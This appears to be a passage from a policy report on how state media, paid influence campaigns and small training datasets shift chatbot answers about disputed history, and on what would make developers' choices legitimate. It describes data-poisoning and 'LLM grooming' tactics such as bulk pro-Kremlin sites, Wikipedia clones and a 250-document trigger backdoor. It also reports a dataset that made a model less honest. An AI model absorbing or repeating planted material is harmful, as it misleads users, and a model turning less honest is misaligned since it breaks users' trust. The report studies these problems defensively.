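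One side of a single dispute can also supply far more text than the other. For a case study of Russia and Ukraine, the researchers had 215,984 English-language articles on all subjects from controlled Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. On most topics about Crimea, 95 to 99 per cent of the factual claims they extracted came from the Russian side. A typical Russian sentence describes Crimea as "rejoining" Russia, while a Ukrainian one describes Russia as annexing it.

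### Retrieving from state media

Li and colleagues also tested how retrieving such articles while answering changes a model's answers. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two open models, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B, 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, each asking which claimant the territory belongs to. When the software retrieved articles only from the country whose language the question was in, answers moved towards that country's claims, and they moved most when the articles were in English. For example, answers to questions in Russian were more partisan on average when the retrieved articles came from Russia's English-language news, which is written for foreigners, than when they came from news written for Russians.

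Retrieving from all the claimants' media at once made answers more consistent across languages, but they agreed less often with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their measure of factual accuracy. Retrieval from state media lowered that agreement in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2, while retrieval from Wikipedia raised it in 7 of 8. The comparison is a little unfair, since the answers of a model given Wikipedia articles will naturally match them. On a question like Dokdo, an answer that differs from Wikipedia's is also not necessarily wrong. The finding that answers follow whichever government's articles the model is given does not depend on that measure. It gives bulk publishers, such as the pro-Russian Pravda network of websites, a reason to get their articles into search results.

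All four models were old by the time the researchers published in October 2026, and newer ones may weigh sources better.

### How much answers vary without any new data

A developer needs to know how much a model's answers already vary before crediting a dataset with a change. Cocu and colleagues found that models sometimes contradicted themselves on Romanian history when a question was repeated or its format changed. The language of the question also made a large difference on some subjects. When the researchers asked whether Transylvania was mostly Romanian in 1918, only 38 per cent of the answers in Hungarian agreed with the consensus across all models and languages. In Russian, agreement was only 31 per cent on continuity in Dacia after the Romans and 15 per cent on whether Ceaușescu's early contributions to public welfare were "irrefutable".

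Cocu and colleagues attribute these differences to national narratives in the training data. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not examine the data. Researchers at Notre Dame's Lucy Family Institute used more than 3,500 prompts in seven languages about four conflicts, and also reported that the choice of language could distort historical answers.

Suppose a developer adds a dataset on Transylvania and the model's answer to a question changes from no to yes. That one change could easily be chance. To show an effect, the developer would have to ask each question many times before and after training, in at least Romanian and Hungarian, and in more than one format.

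### Eighty questions and answers

Post-training takes far less text than pretraining. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, an early demonstration from OpenAI, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 on only 80 questions and answers. They first wrote down the position they wanted the model to take on subjects such as injustice, health and terrorism, then had a professional writer compose answers of 40 to 340 words. Seventy questions covered broad topics, including history, and ten addressed areas where the model had done badly.

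Human raters then scored new answers from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the intended position. The average rose from 2.79 to 3.87 on injustice and inequality, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism. A comparison set of encyclopedia and book extracts had much less effect, so good writing alone did not explain the change. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, improved the most. Of the 40 test questions, 34 resembled nothing in the training set, so the model had extended the positions to new subjects.

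The figures are dated. GPT-3 had none of the post-training that now gives chatbots settled ways of answering, so the 80 answers had little to override. Two of the paper's cautions still apply to disputed history. Solaiman and Dennison expected their choice of historical topics to have a Western bias because they worked in English. They also suspected that the small dataset drew out material already in the model's pretraining data, and that the method might therefore work poorly for cultures with little text in that data. A few dozen example answers could more easily train a chatbot to mention Popov, who is already in its pretraining data, than teach it the contents of an unpublished wartime diary.

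Later researchers have confirmed that a small number of documents can implant a behaviour in a model. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that beliefs set through the prompt gave way more easily than beliefs set through training when a user argued back over several turns. In experiments for *Believe It or Not* (2025), changing the people and institutions that vouched for a false statement did not strongly affect how far the model came to believe it. A developer therefore can't count on a model to discount a doubtful source and has to check provenance before training.

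### Effects outside the subject of the dataset

A model that applies a lesson to new questions may also apply it where nobody wanted it to. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used OpenAI's training service to train GPT-4.1, a commercial model, on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers. One set contained 200 answers on economics from a free-market viewpoint, and another contained the same questions with answers from a left-wing viewpoint. Each answer was factually defensible and named no party or politician, and all the sets passed OpenAI's automatic screening.

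The models' answers shifted on subjects the sets never mentioned, including criminal justice and the environment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift across unrelated subjects was about 0.19 to the right for the first set and 0.17 to the left for the second. Training on fifty answers that gave workplace advice moved the model almost as far left as the economics set had. Some replies were extreme. After training on 62 ordinary business questions with a free-market slant, the model wrote that the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, "hit a nerve". The researchers got such replies by asking leading questions, and the models' answers to a standard opinion survey shifted only slightly.

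Graham and colleagues also trained a model on economics answers meant to be balanced, and it too moved to the right of the original, GPT-4.1. Either the answers had a slant or GPT-4.1 started to the left of them. Someone who assembles a neutral dataset on a border dispute could have the same difficulty explaining a shift in a model's answers, because the shift depends on where the model starts as well as on what the dataset contains.

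Tone alone can change a model's answers about history. In another test, the researchers wrote 100 accurate answers about food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine. The model trained on them became 0.38 more credulous, on the same kind of scale, across ten history questions, although the training set contained no history. The figure is rough because there were only ten questions, but answers about health, science and parenting shifted similarly.

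The effect was weaker in Gemma-3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, which moved 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left after training on the two economics sets. Mixing in an equal amount of general training data removed only part of the effect in GPT-4.1. The left-leaning version kept about half its shift, and the right-leaning version still differed clearly from the original on 2 of 10 subjects. Both experiments trained a finished model on a narrow set and little else, so a developer that blends a small historical dataset into a large post-training programme might see a smaller shift.

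Historical material carries its own risk because it is often written in the language of its period. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) recounts how training on outdated bird names led a model to answer as though it were living in the nineteenth century, a phenomenon Betley and colleagues called "weird generalization" in December 2025. Other narrow datasets in the same work produced different period voices, or a slant towards Israel. A set of translated newspaper reports from 1895 could teach a model accurate facts about Popov's receiver and also encourage it to write about empire or race as people did then. The bird-name result is a reason to test for this effect, but it doesn't show that it would happen.

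Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a dataset for teaching business skills made Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model, less honest, an effect discovered only after the model's release.

Ye and colleagues then built an automated search for datasets that look ordinary but have side effects, and found 6,575. Because they were looking for such datasets, and mostly used a very small open model, the total does not indicate how common the problem is in normal work. Their test of human reviewers is more useful for anyone who has to approve a dataset. Machine-learning researchers read samples from 64 datasets and tried to predict a side effect of each. They were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 86 per cent for a leading AI model.

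So a panel of historians could verify every sentence about Popov and still not foresee how training on those sentences would change a model's answers about the telephone or the Russian Empire. Graham and colleagues suggest first checking a model without training it, by putting a few of the examples in its prompt and seeing which way its answers on other subjects shift. In their tests this usually showed the direction of the shift, but it understated the size and missed some shifts altogether, so the developer would still have to train a trial copy and question it on a wide range of subjects.

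## Open proposals and hidden campaigns by outside groups

A developer can train a trial copy of its model to see how a dataset changes the answers, but this doesn't show who paid for the dataset or why. To help find out, the developer can ask whether the proposer names its sponsor, and whether it sends the material to the developer or leaves it on the web for crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines and training corpora. The developer can also ask whether the material includes evidence that others can check, and whether people who disagree can answer it.

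If the Russian government wanted chatbots to give Popov more credit for radio, it could openly send a developer scans and translations of reports from 1895, and publish them so that Italian historians could respond. That would be an attempt at correction, even if the developer rejected it. Publishing signed articles that make Popov's case and leave out Marconi's would be advocacy. Funding a history website with a neutral name and not disclosing the funding would be covert influence.

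Real campaigns often mix open and hidden methods. Knowing who sponsored a source can help a developer decide how carefully to check it, but it is weak evidence of accuracy, since a secretly funded article can be accurate and a signed dataset can be false. Publishing text where crawlers can collect it isn't suspicious in itself, since every historian with a website does it, but a developer may then train on the text without ever having decided to accept it.

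### South Korea's heritage campaigns

South Korea's heritage agency has run the most open campaigns of this kind. The Asia Business Daily reported that its "AI learning challenge", the contest in which students submitted screenshots of corrected answers, ran until 17 August 2025 and offered small prizes. The sponsor was clearly identified and the evidence was good, but the entries went to the organisers, who could not change any model.

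That September the agency's research institute signed an agreement with the Voluntary Agency Network of Korea (VANK), a civic group founded in 1999 that trains young people to challenge foreign textbooks' and websites' accounts of Korean history, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Correcting Misinformation on Korean Cultural Heritage Provided by AI*. Together they recruited "AI cultural heritage ambassadors". The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *국립문화유산연구원·반크, ‘글로벌 AI 문화유산 홍보대사’ 1기 마무리* that the first 128 spent January 2026 comparing chatbots' answers with the institute's reference website, and that they wrote corrective material and requested corrections. In one case a portal search had confused the five-storey pagoda at the Jeongnimsa temple site in Buyeo with the three-storey pagoda at Bulguksa in Gyeongju.

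A second group of 76 finished in July 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *Deoksugung Fountain Mistaken for Changdeokgung Pond?* describes the group's best-known find, an AI system that turned the fountain at Deoksugung, a palace in Seoul, into a pond like the one in another palace's garden. The institute commended 61 participants across the two groups. Neither 정 nor The Asia Business Daily identifies who received the requests or mentions any developer that changed a model or a product in response. By contrast, Seo Kyungduk, who protested about Dokdo, wrote directly to OpenAI.

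All these examples are plain errors that a photograph or a court record can settle. A government website is a reasonable reference for correcting them, but a poor one for a dispute in which the government is a party. The institute also plans an "AI standard prompt", a set of criteria meant to block non-standard names, unverified interpretations and distorted context. After a trial run, it hopes to make these criteria a national guideline for AI. Officials would then have to decide whether Gari Ledyard's argument about the Mongol script and the Korean alphabet is an unverified interpretation or a respectable scholarly view. The published plan gives Ledyard's supporters no way to reply.

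### Taiwan's training corpus

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs opened a public corpus of AI training text in December 2025, with more than 2,000 datasets and 600 million tokens from over 200 agencies, according to its announcement, *Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Goes Online!* The corpus has since doubled to more than 1.2 billion tokens. The education ministry contributed dictionaries of Taiwanese, Hakka and Mandarin, and other contributors include the Council of Indigenous Peoples and the Hakka Affairs Council. The digital ministry's *Taiwan AI Training Corpus* lists history and cultural heritage among the subjects.

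Anyone can search the corpus, and developers can apply to train on it under a single standard licence instead of negotiating with each agency. *Government Supports AI Through Open Data*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, lists Google among the applicants, along with the team behind TAIDE, a language model that Taiwan's government funds. Google's application doesn't show that it trained on the corpus. Even if it did, the corpus is small, with 1.2 billion tokens, equal to 1/12,500 of the text used to train the first Apertus model. The corpus could matter far more to TAIDE, whose developers further train Meta's Llama models on Taiwanese data.

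Taiwan's corpus does well on three of the four questions, because the agencies put their names to the texts, offer them to developers and let others read them. It does less well on the fourth, whether people who disagree have a chance to answer. Few people will want to contest a Hakka dictionary, but more may contest the culture ministry's heritage material. The digital ministry praises that material for reflecting "the historical memory of Taiwan's land and people", and Taiwan's parties disagree about what that memory is. The defence ministry also won an award for the texts it contributed. Local governments and private organisations may add material later, which would widen the range of views, but the digital ministry's announcements describe no procedure for disputing a text already in the corpus.

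Ko Ju-Chun, a legislator from the opposition Kuomintang, told Domino Theory that civic groups such as g0v and the Open Culture Foundation should be able to audit TAIDE, Taiwan's state-backed AI, for misuse by the government. Ko said this before the corpus existed, but the argument applies at least as well to a store of texts that any developer may use. Such groups could start with the texts that are already open. Ko also hoped that digitising Taiwan's "national consciousness" could help forge an identity above the rival accounts of what Taiwan is. A developer that treated such a corpus as a neutral reference would be taking part in that political project, perhaps without noticing.

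### What South Korea's auditors found

Official datasets can also fail for more ordinary reasons. South Korea's science ministry spent more than 1.6 trillion won, about $1.1 billion, on 908 AI training datasets between 2017 and 2024. In August 2026 the state auditor reported that faulty annotation and mismatched files made some public datasets difficult or impossible to train on, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI training-data push marred by duplication, quality gaps, audit finds* (2026). Agencies had also paid for the same work twice. All 1,000 images in a dataset from the privacy regulator resembled part of a dataset the ministry already had.

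None of the faults listed in MLex's summary concerns history. But a clerk or a simple program could detect them, and an agency that misses mismatched files will probably also miss a slanted account of a border.

Better checks of the same sort would not close that gap. Two weeks after the audit, the ministry released 29 more datasets, totalling 1.56 trillion tokens, that five teams had assembled for a national AI project. The Korean journalist 최 (2026) writes in *과기정통부, '독파모' 학습 데이터 29종 개방⋯1.56조 토큰 규모* that officials first checked them for quality, personal information, harmful content and licence restrictions. One dataset, from SK Telecom, holds about 10,000 examples for testing a model's safety, based on Korean law and on values described as universal in Korean society. The checks can establish that the file opens and the licence is sound, but someone else would have to judge whether Koreans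 do share those values.

### Clock Tower X

Israel's government has paid for the best-documented attempt to influence chatbots from outside. In August 2025 Clock Tower X, a firm led by Brad Parscale, a former manager of Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, drafted a $6 million contract for publicity work in the United States. The firm works for Israel through the advertising group Havas. Its official filing gives the purpose as combating antisemitism, but the services include "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Responsible Statecraft interprets this as influencing how chatbots such as ChatGPT present a topic.

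Besides targeting chatbots, Clock Tower X committed to reaching 50 million views a month, with at least 80 per cent of the content aimed at young adults and teenagers. NoonPost's *How does Israeli propaganda creep into AI answers about Gaza?* (2026), which is openly hostile to Israel but describes the documents in detail, also reports a monthly quota of 100 original pieces and 5,000 variants.

The contract was originally worth $6 million. Poulson's *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* reports that a December 2025 filing put it at $9 million. The schedule that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in June lists seven further monthly payments of $4.5 million from April to October, a total of $31.5 million. In July, Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* added all three amounts to reach $46.5 million. That total is correct if the $9 million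 was new money. If it included the original $6 million, as Poulson's description of an increase "from $6 million to $9 million" suggests, the total is $40.5 million. The share spent on chatbots is unknown because the schedule labels all seven payments "Digital Advertising", and the campaign also sends text messages and buys advertisements.

Parscale's team built a set of websites, at least eleven according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*. Paxpoint covers Israel's commitment to peace, Allyvia covers its alliance with the United States, and Justorium covers law. Another, Cognitura, calls itself a "research and education platform". One article on the sites asserts that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organisations. Drop Site concludes that the sites' main audience is software, because most of them draw only a few hundred visitors a month.

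Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests, built an imitation AI platform to see which pages it would pick up. Pages with solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure did best, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026). Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly and that the work only makes a client's facts "eligible" for an answer. That is a fair description of retrieval, but it also means that paid campaigns will learn to copy the qualities careful readers look for in an honest source.

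#### The defence that the work is disclosed

The Foreign Agents Registration Act, a US law, requires people who do publicity or political work for foreign governments to register and to label what they distribute. Parscale rejects the charge of secrecy. He told the Washington Examiner that the firm's public filings disclose all of its activities, that the sites correct false claims by Iran, and that the work is not a "foreign influence campaign".

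The record largely supports Parscale on the filings. The firm submitted copies of its published material sixteen times in July 2026 alone, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's index. Every site has a notice at the bottom of the page that Clock Tower X distributes the material on behalf of the State of Israel. Craig Holman, who studies lobbying at the campaign group Public Citizen, still considers the effort far from normal lobbying and had never heard of a lobbyist manipulating search results.

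A website can fully disclose its sponsor under American law with a label at the foot of the page, but chatbot users usually don't see the page. Drop Site News asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint, an easy test because the question named the site. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned that the site belongs to an Israeli campaign, but Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot did not. When Drop Site asked Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, it answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its top source. Developers could fix much of this problem by having their software pass sponsor labels to the model with the text and requiring the model to repeat them.

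The campaign also posts its material online for crawlers to collect instead of offering it to developers, and its opponents can respond only by building their own sites.

#### Whether it worked

Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using its material but declined to share data. Axios searched ChatGPT with wording from one of the sites and got no citations of any of them. The Washington Examiner also got none from ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. A few months later, Drop Site got citations from Perplexity and Copilot. The results could differ because citation depends on the chatbot, the question and the date. No test compared a chatbot's answer with the one it would have given without the site, so the tests show that the material reached users but not that it changed the chatbots' conclusions.

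The evidence on training is thinner. NoonPost reports that Drop Site found 912 captures of the sites between January and June 2026 in Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages from which many developers build their corpora. Developers filter that archive heavily, so a capture doesn't show that any of them kept the page. Drop Site also cites an Anthropic experiment in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a "backdoor" in a model, so that a rare trigger phrase made it produce gibberish. No other text counteracts a made-up trigger phrase, whereas a model has already learned from an enormous number of pages about Israel and Gaza. A closer comparison is Waight and colleagues' experiment, in which 6,400 articles shifted a small model under conditions that favoured a large effect.

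A related campaign deals with history more directly. In the summer of 2026, Havas hired another firm, Piro, whose work includes a $100,000 "Fact-Based Content Initiative" for Israel's foreign ministry, according to The Jerusalem Post. NoonPost says Politico linked the money to reports from the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. Hanover published at least 100 reports in a burst that began on 6 August. They cover genocide, apartheid and the history of 1948, and their titles are often worded the way a user might ask the question. Hanover names its funders on its website and says they do not choose topics or review drafts. In Politico's tests, ChatGPT and Perplexity repeatedly cited Hanover in reply to neutral questions.

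Developers have said little about these efforts. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Clock Tower X allegedly hired by Israeli government to create 'pro-Israel' content* records that OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet did not answer questions sent in October 2025. Anthropic did tell the Washington Examiner that it reviews cases where poor sources reach users and tries to make such cases rarer.

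### The Pravda network and Project 2026

Russian campaigns do worse on all four questions. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, many on sites named after Ukrainian towns. Few people read them. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, inferred that the network was aimed at chatbots and warned of "LLM grooming", which means publishing text in bulk so that language models absorb it.

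The articles can also reach a model through sites that developers trust. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda links among Wikipedia's sources and in the notes that X users add to misleading posts. A developer that blocked all 150 addresses would still take in anything an editor had copied from them.

For years, observers could only infer the aim of such networks. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported on 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under US, British and EU sanctions. The documents describe "Project 2026", a plan to influence search results and language models, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia creates fake Wikipedia-style sites to influence AI and users* (2026). For Germany, the planners counted about 200,000 web pages, which they intended to update monthly and use to "train" six AI platforms. For Armenia,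 they wanted a copy of Wikipedia with pro-Russian narratives on its most popular pages. Bloomberg found three such sites, which their hosting company later shut down.

The planners' technique is harder to filter out than crude falsehoods. A clone made mostly of genuine Wikipedia text will pass as reliable when a program samples it. A fake think tank in the files, the "World Center for Strategic Studies", rewrote studies by reputable institutes and changed their conclusions. In one case it added a political and economic crisis in Europe that the original study didn't mention. A developer that checked only whether the cited study existed would miss the change.

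Most of the documents lack the company's logo, but European officials and researchers judged them authentic from their content and style. Bloomberg confirmed that 42 websites shown in the screenshots existed, nearly all at one Russian internet address. The files are much better evidence of what the company intended than of what it achieved. Contractors who depend on Kremlin money have a reason to exaggerate their results, and one document lists 86 million views for a false story about the Ukrainian president's mother, including some generated by the network's own accounts.

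### How often chatbots repeat planted claims

The most quoted measure comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In March 2025 it tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network, The Decoder reports. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33 per cent of their answers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots*.

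*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in the Harvard Misinformation Review, found that chatbots supported a false claim in 21 of 416 answers, or 5 per cent. Its researchers collected the answers on one day in April 2025 by asking four chatbots 13 questions, four times each from both Manchester and Bern. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site. All of these were replies to narrow questions on subjects that mainstream outlets had hardly covered, such as supposed biological laboratories in Armenia, and none were replies to questions about well-known and widely debunked claims.

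The researchers therefore blame data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources have covered so little that a search returns whatever else has been published. They also fault NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, choosing obscure ones, and counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it. The choice of questions explains much of the gap between 33 and 5 per cent, since the average depends on how many obscure questions are included.

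The reply is weaker as an argument against deliberate planting. A campaign that invents an event creates its own data void, because nobody else has written about something that never happened. The researchers concede that voids can be artificial, and Lawfare argues that accidental exposure and deliberate seeding both play a part. The 5 per cent figure also excludes about ten answers that listed Pravda among "conflicting reports" without endorsing the false claim. This omission is serious for disputed history, because a campaign of denial can often succeed just by creating false balance.

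A more recent test, reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), is fairly encouraging. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. In July 2026, they asked six chatbots with web access about each story twice, once neutrally and once as if it were true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots let false claims pass unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries above those results let them pass more often than either.

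Some failures were partial. Meta AI attributed an invented story about Ukrainian soldiers to a real French magazine, but the sixth paragraph of its answer included a statement that it could find no official confirmation. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones, which suggests planted pages still do some harm. Google disputed the method and said the questions were rare.

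The three tests do not show a steady improvement. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) had already reported that chatbots debunked 75 per cent of false claims and repeated 20 per cent. One month later, its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) gave a repetition rate of 35 per cent. Such a large change in a month probably reflects the choice of stories and chatbots as well as any change in the models. NPR's questions were also all in English, whereas Waight and colleagues found the marks of state media mainly in other languages.

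The result does not carry over easily to history either. NPR asked about recent events that NewsGuard had already fact-checked, and a chatbot with web access could often find a similar fact check. There is no such fact check for why Palestinians left their homes in 1948, and a site like Hanover's can select true statements that no fact checker would mark false. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich whom NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools err more often where there are many doubtful sources and few reliable ones, and that fact-checking articles can help greatly once they enter a model's training data. On that evidence, historians who publish sourced and readable accounts in languages with little else online would protect chatbots' answers better than volunteers who correct chatbots one conversation at a time.

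## What would make a decision on disputed history legitimate

A developer that trains on historians' accounts still has to choose which historians, and someone will object to the choice. They may complain that the developer got the history wrong, or that it should not have been the one to decide. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* (Nyrup, 2021) separates these complaints. A decision is right if it is the correct thing to do, and legitimate if someone with the moral authority to decide made it in an appropriate way.

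### A correct finding and a fair trial

In 1940 the Soviet secret police shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners, many of them officers, and buried several thousand in the forest of Katyn, near Smolensk. German troops found the graves in 1943. As Gregory recounts in *Lenin's Brain*, German investigators questioned witnesses, exhumed bodies and correctly blamed the Soviet Union. But Germany was at war with the Soviet Union and had murdered many Poles itself. Its propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, released the findings to set Poland's exiled government against Moscow. Nobody outside Germany had reason to accept its authority. According to the Hoover Institution, decades passed before the world understood that the Nazis had told the truth about Katyn.

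An Israeli trial is close to the opposite case. In 1988 a court in Jerusalem convicted John Demjanjuk, a retired car worker from Ohio, of being "Ivan the Terrible", a notorious guard at the Treblinka death camp, and sentenced him to death. The court sat in public, heard survivors and allowed an appeal. In 1993 Israel's Supreme Court overturned the verdict, partly on evidence that became available after the Soviet Union collapsed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Demjanjuk and justice*. The judges found reasonable doubt, not proof of innocence, and Germany later tried Demjanjuk for crimes at another camp, Sobibor. Someone who thinks the first verdict was wrong can still accept that the court had the authority to reach it.

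Legitimacy is also different from acceptance. Nyrup stresses that people *ought* to accept a legitimate decision, whether or not they do. A government that denies a massacre therefore can't make a ruling illegitimate just by rejecting it. A chatbot's answer also doesn't become legitimate because millions of users accept it without knowing it is disputed.

### Participation, process and results

In 1970 the political scientist Fritz Scharpf divided democratic legitimacy into input and output. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation, chiefly through elections, and output legitimacy from policies that solve their problems. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds "throughput", the process between the two. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether officials work effectively and transparently, answer for what they do, and consult the people concerned.

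Good results can make up for limited participation, and strong participation can make up for mediocre results. Schmidt argues that a good process can't make up for weaknesses in either, but that an incompetent, corrupt or biased process discredits a decision no matter how many people took part or how good the results were. The German finding on Katyn is an example of a decision discredited by its process.

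Scharpf concluded that the European Union had to rely mainly on results for its legitimacy, because it had no directly elected government and its citizens had no strong common identity. An AI developer whose chatbot answers questions in both Seoul and Tokyo is in a weaker position, because it has no electorate and the two publics disagree about what a good answer would be on a subject like Dokdo. It has to depend heavily on process, which according to Schmidt can't make a decision legitimate on its own, but it can at least get the undisputed facts right.

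The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin worked on a similar problem in health care, where insurers and public agencies have to refuse some treatments. Some countries first set up national commissions to agree on principles for rationing, but the principles were too general to settle real cases, as Daniels (2000) explains in *Accountability for reasonableness*. Daniels and Sabin proposed a fair procedure that people could accept while still disagreeing about principles.

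Daniels and Sabin's procedure has four conditions. Decision-makers must publish their reasons. These must be reasons that fair-minded people who want terms they can justify to one another would accept as relevant. There must be a way to challenge and revise decisions when new evidence or arguments emerge. Voluntary or public regulation must enforce these three conditions. In an update of *Accountability for reasonableness*, Daniels and Sabin (2008) add that wider requirements of justice still apply, so a fair procedure can't justify a discriminatory decision.

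Suppose Japan's foreign ministry objects to a dataset on Dokdo. If it complains that the dataset mistranslates a document from 1905, a fair-minded Korean would agree that the complaint is relevant. But nobody outside the ministry needs to give any weight to a complaint that the dataset embarrasses Japan.

Nyrup suggests that legislators could require procedures of this kind inside technology companies, but they fit disputed history imperfectly. Members of a hospital committee may disagree about priorities but share the aim of meeting patients' needs fairly, while a ministry may not want an accurate account. Health rationing also depends heavily on values, whereas a dispute about the past usually depends on evidence too, and a panel could meet all four conditions without having a member who can read the documents.

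Elections can also help make a decision legitimate. The US Congress passed the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health law, after a good deal of private bargaining, and the law still seems legitimate, largely because voters had elected the people who bargained. A developer's staff can't defend their decisions this way because voters didn't elect them.

### Five criteria for judging a decider

*Who decides who goes first?*, a 2025 article on health care, recommends working out what a fair decision requires before choosing who should make it, because the choice of decider can strengthen or weaken those requirements. For disputed history, the theories above support five criteria: competence, independence from the parties, a hearing for those affected, published reasons, and a route of appeal.

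Competence means being able to assess the evidence, in its original language if necessary. The philosopher Fabienne Peter argues that political legitimacy depends both on respect for citizens' will and on how decisions respond to evidence. A popular vote naming King Sejo as the creator of the Korean alphabet would have no authority, however many people took part.

Independence means that whoever decides answers to neither side and gains nothing from either result. Daniels and Sabin do not list it separately, but it follows from Schmidt's point about biased processes. After the Soviet Union recovered the area around Katyn, its Special Commission investigated the killings there and in January 1944 blamed the Germans. The commission's members had access to the graves and the witnesses, but they worked for the state that had carried out the killings.

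A hearing lets people whose history a model will describe submit evidence and objections before anyone decides. Nyrup gives the example of gay activists in the 1980s who opposed reporting HIV infections by name because they expected exposure to bring discrimination. Officials who followed the majority's preference would have missed that reason. The number of people heard matters too. Daniels notes that the one lay member of a committee on new technologies for heart care was less effective than the three on a similar committee for cancer care. A single descendant on a panel of professors could likewise be less effective than several.

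Published reasons let the losing side check whether anyone considered its evidence. A developer could publish where a dataset came from, which sources it relied on, and how it answered the main objections. Announcing only that "experts reviewed the material" would not be enough.

An appeal lets a decision-maker correct a mistake, as Israel's Supreme Court did. A court can free a prisoner on appeal, but a developer can't reliably remove one dataset's influence from the weights of a model it has already released. Objectors therefore need a chance to speak before training and again before the next version.

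Enforcement matters for all five criteria. If a developer can cancel its appeals procedure whenever a case becomes embarrassing, objectors can rely only on its goodwill. A law or contract would give them firmer protection.

### Where the criteria conflict

The people with the best claim to be heard are often parties to the dispute. Descendants of Armenians who survived the deportations have family papers and a strong interest in a model's answers about 1915, but they are not independent. Courts let parties give evidence and argue their case but not judge it, and a developer could do the same.

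Competence and independence also conflict. Most people who can read the older documents on Dokdo are Korean or Japanese, and many of them work at institutions funded by one of the two governments. A panel of specialists from both countries would therefore be less independent than a panel of Brazilian engineers, who would have no stake in the islands but could not interpret the documents.

Publishing the reasons for a decision can endanger a witness who lives under the government they accuse. Withholding the name protects the witness but makes the testimony harder to check. Detailed reasons also show paid campaigners what to imitate, much as Clock Tower X's partners tested which pages an AI system would pick up.

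A movement that promotes denial could appeal every ruling forever. One remedy is to accept only appeals that present new evidence or identify a fault in the procedure. That rule would still have admitted the Soviet files in Demjanjuk's case.

### The argument for leaving the data alone

A developer could avoid these decisions by leaving the training data alone. The argument for doing so is that any choice between historical accounts is partisan, and a company that serves everyone ought to be neutral. On this view, the web reflects what people have written, so a developer that does not choose passes on the record without taking a side.

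The worry behind this argument is serious because nobody elected AI developers to settle the history of Dokdo, and one company's mistake could reach more readers than any textbook.

Choosing is partisan in the sense that almost any change to a dataset on a dispute will help one side. But a change can help one side without taking that side, just as a judge may rule for one party because the evidence requires it. Correcting an uncontested error, such as replacing Sejo with Sejong, isn't partisan in any useful sense. The case for calling a choice partisan is stronger on contested claims, since even the order in which an answer presents two positions can favour one of them.

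*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) gives the premise broader support, arguing that AI can't be neutral because people produce and select its data. It also argues that inaction can't achieve neutrality, so anyone who uses the first argument to oppose developers making these choices has to answer the second.

Text on the web leaves out what people could not publish. In communist Poland, censors kept Soviet guilt for Katyn out of the press for four decades. A model trained only on those newspapers would have learned the Soviet version, although many Polish families knew it was false. The problem persists, as Waight and colleagues showed by tracing Chinese state-scripted news into training data. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the same researchers add that governments may have shaped models inadvertently by controlling what their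 own citizens could read. They found no evidence that governments had deliberately targeted models in the past, but they expect governments to try.

To offset censorship in training data, a developer can add existing documents, such as émigré memoirs or opened archives, or label state-scripted articles as such. Neither method requires the developer to guess what people would have written in a free country. Inventing the missing text would, and it is fair to object to it on that ground.

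Developers cannot be neutral by refusing to choose, because they already make choices when they filter pages, remove duplicates, decide how much text to include in each language, and write rules for raters. A narrower and much more plausible position is that developers may apply general rules against spam or copied text but should not pick between accounts of the past. General rules are harder to bend towards a favoured country, and outsiders can check whether a developer applies them evenly. But they still have uneven effects, and a developer that knows a campaign has flooded its corpus with one account of the past helps the campaign by doing nothing.

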